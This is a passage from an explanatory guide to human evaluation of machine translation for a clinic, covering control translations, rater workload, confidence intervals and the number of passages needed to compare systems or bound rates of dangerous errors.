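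The raters also need to score human translations of some passages, perhaps 20, mixed in with the rest. This kind of control exposed the problem with the Maasai ratings at WMT25, and it also shows what score to expect from a competent translator. Kanojia and colleagues found that 10.8% of the human post-edited passages in the WMT26 ratings scored below 50 out of 100, though the languages were well supported. If raters accept 85% of the human translations, a system is doing well if they accept 80% of its translations.

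A clinic should leave two Pearmut options switched off here. One marks suspected errors in advance using a quality estimation model, which may be unreliable in the language and could mislead the raters. The other sends raters more output from whichever system is ahead, which identifies the best system faster but leaves fewer ratings for estimating how good the others are.

Testing one direction with two systems, 100 passages, 20 human translations and two raters requires 440 ratings. At two minutes each, that is about 15 hours in total, or a long working day for each rater.

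### What 100 passages can show

Suppose that the raters accept 70 of a system's 100 translations. The true rate over all the clinic's texts could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 passages would have given a different count. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* passages, known as the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For p = 0.7 and n = 100 this gives 0.693 ± 0.088, or about 60% to 78%. If the clinic had decided that at least 80% must be acceptable, the system has failed. If the requirement was 65%, the test hasn't settled the matter.

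| Passages | Acceptable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many passages. Having a second rater score the same 100 passages doesn't narrow it, because the sample size is still 100, but it shows whether the judgements can be trusted.

Comparing two systems takes more passages than estimating the level of one. If each system translates different texts, the number of passages that each one needs is about

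n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of acceptable translations. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To separate 70% from 80%, this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 291 passages for each system.

Fewer passages are needed if both systems translate the same ones. Only passages on which exactly one system is acceptable help to tell the systems apart. If *s* is the share of such passages and *d* is the difference between the two systems, the number of passages needed is roughly 7.85 × s / d². The last column below assumes that *s* is 25%.

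| True shares acceptable | Passages per system, different texts | Passages in all, same texts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 50 |
| 70% and 80% | 291 | 197 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,248 | 785 |

With 100 shared passages, a tester can detect only large differences between two systems. If exactly one system's translation is acceptable on 25 of the passages, with A's acceptable on 16 and B's on 9, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. A's would have to be the acceptable one on at least 18 of the 25 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

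This limit matters less in a low-resource language than in German, because the systems differ more in quality. Two Bhojpuri readers checking fifty passages would easily have caught Shy-hunyuan-MT's failure at WMT25.

If the raters find no dangerous mistakes in 100 passages, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system that makes such mistakes in 3% of passages has about a 5% chance of making none in 100. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passages without a dangerous mistake.
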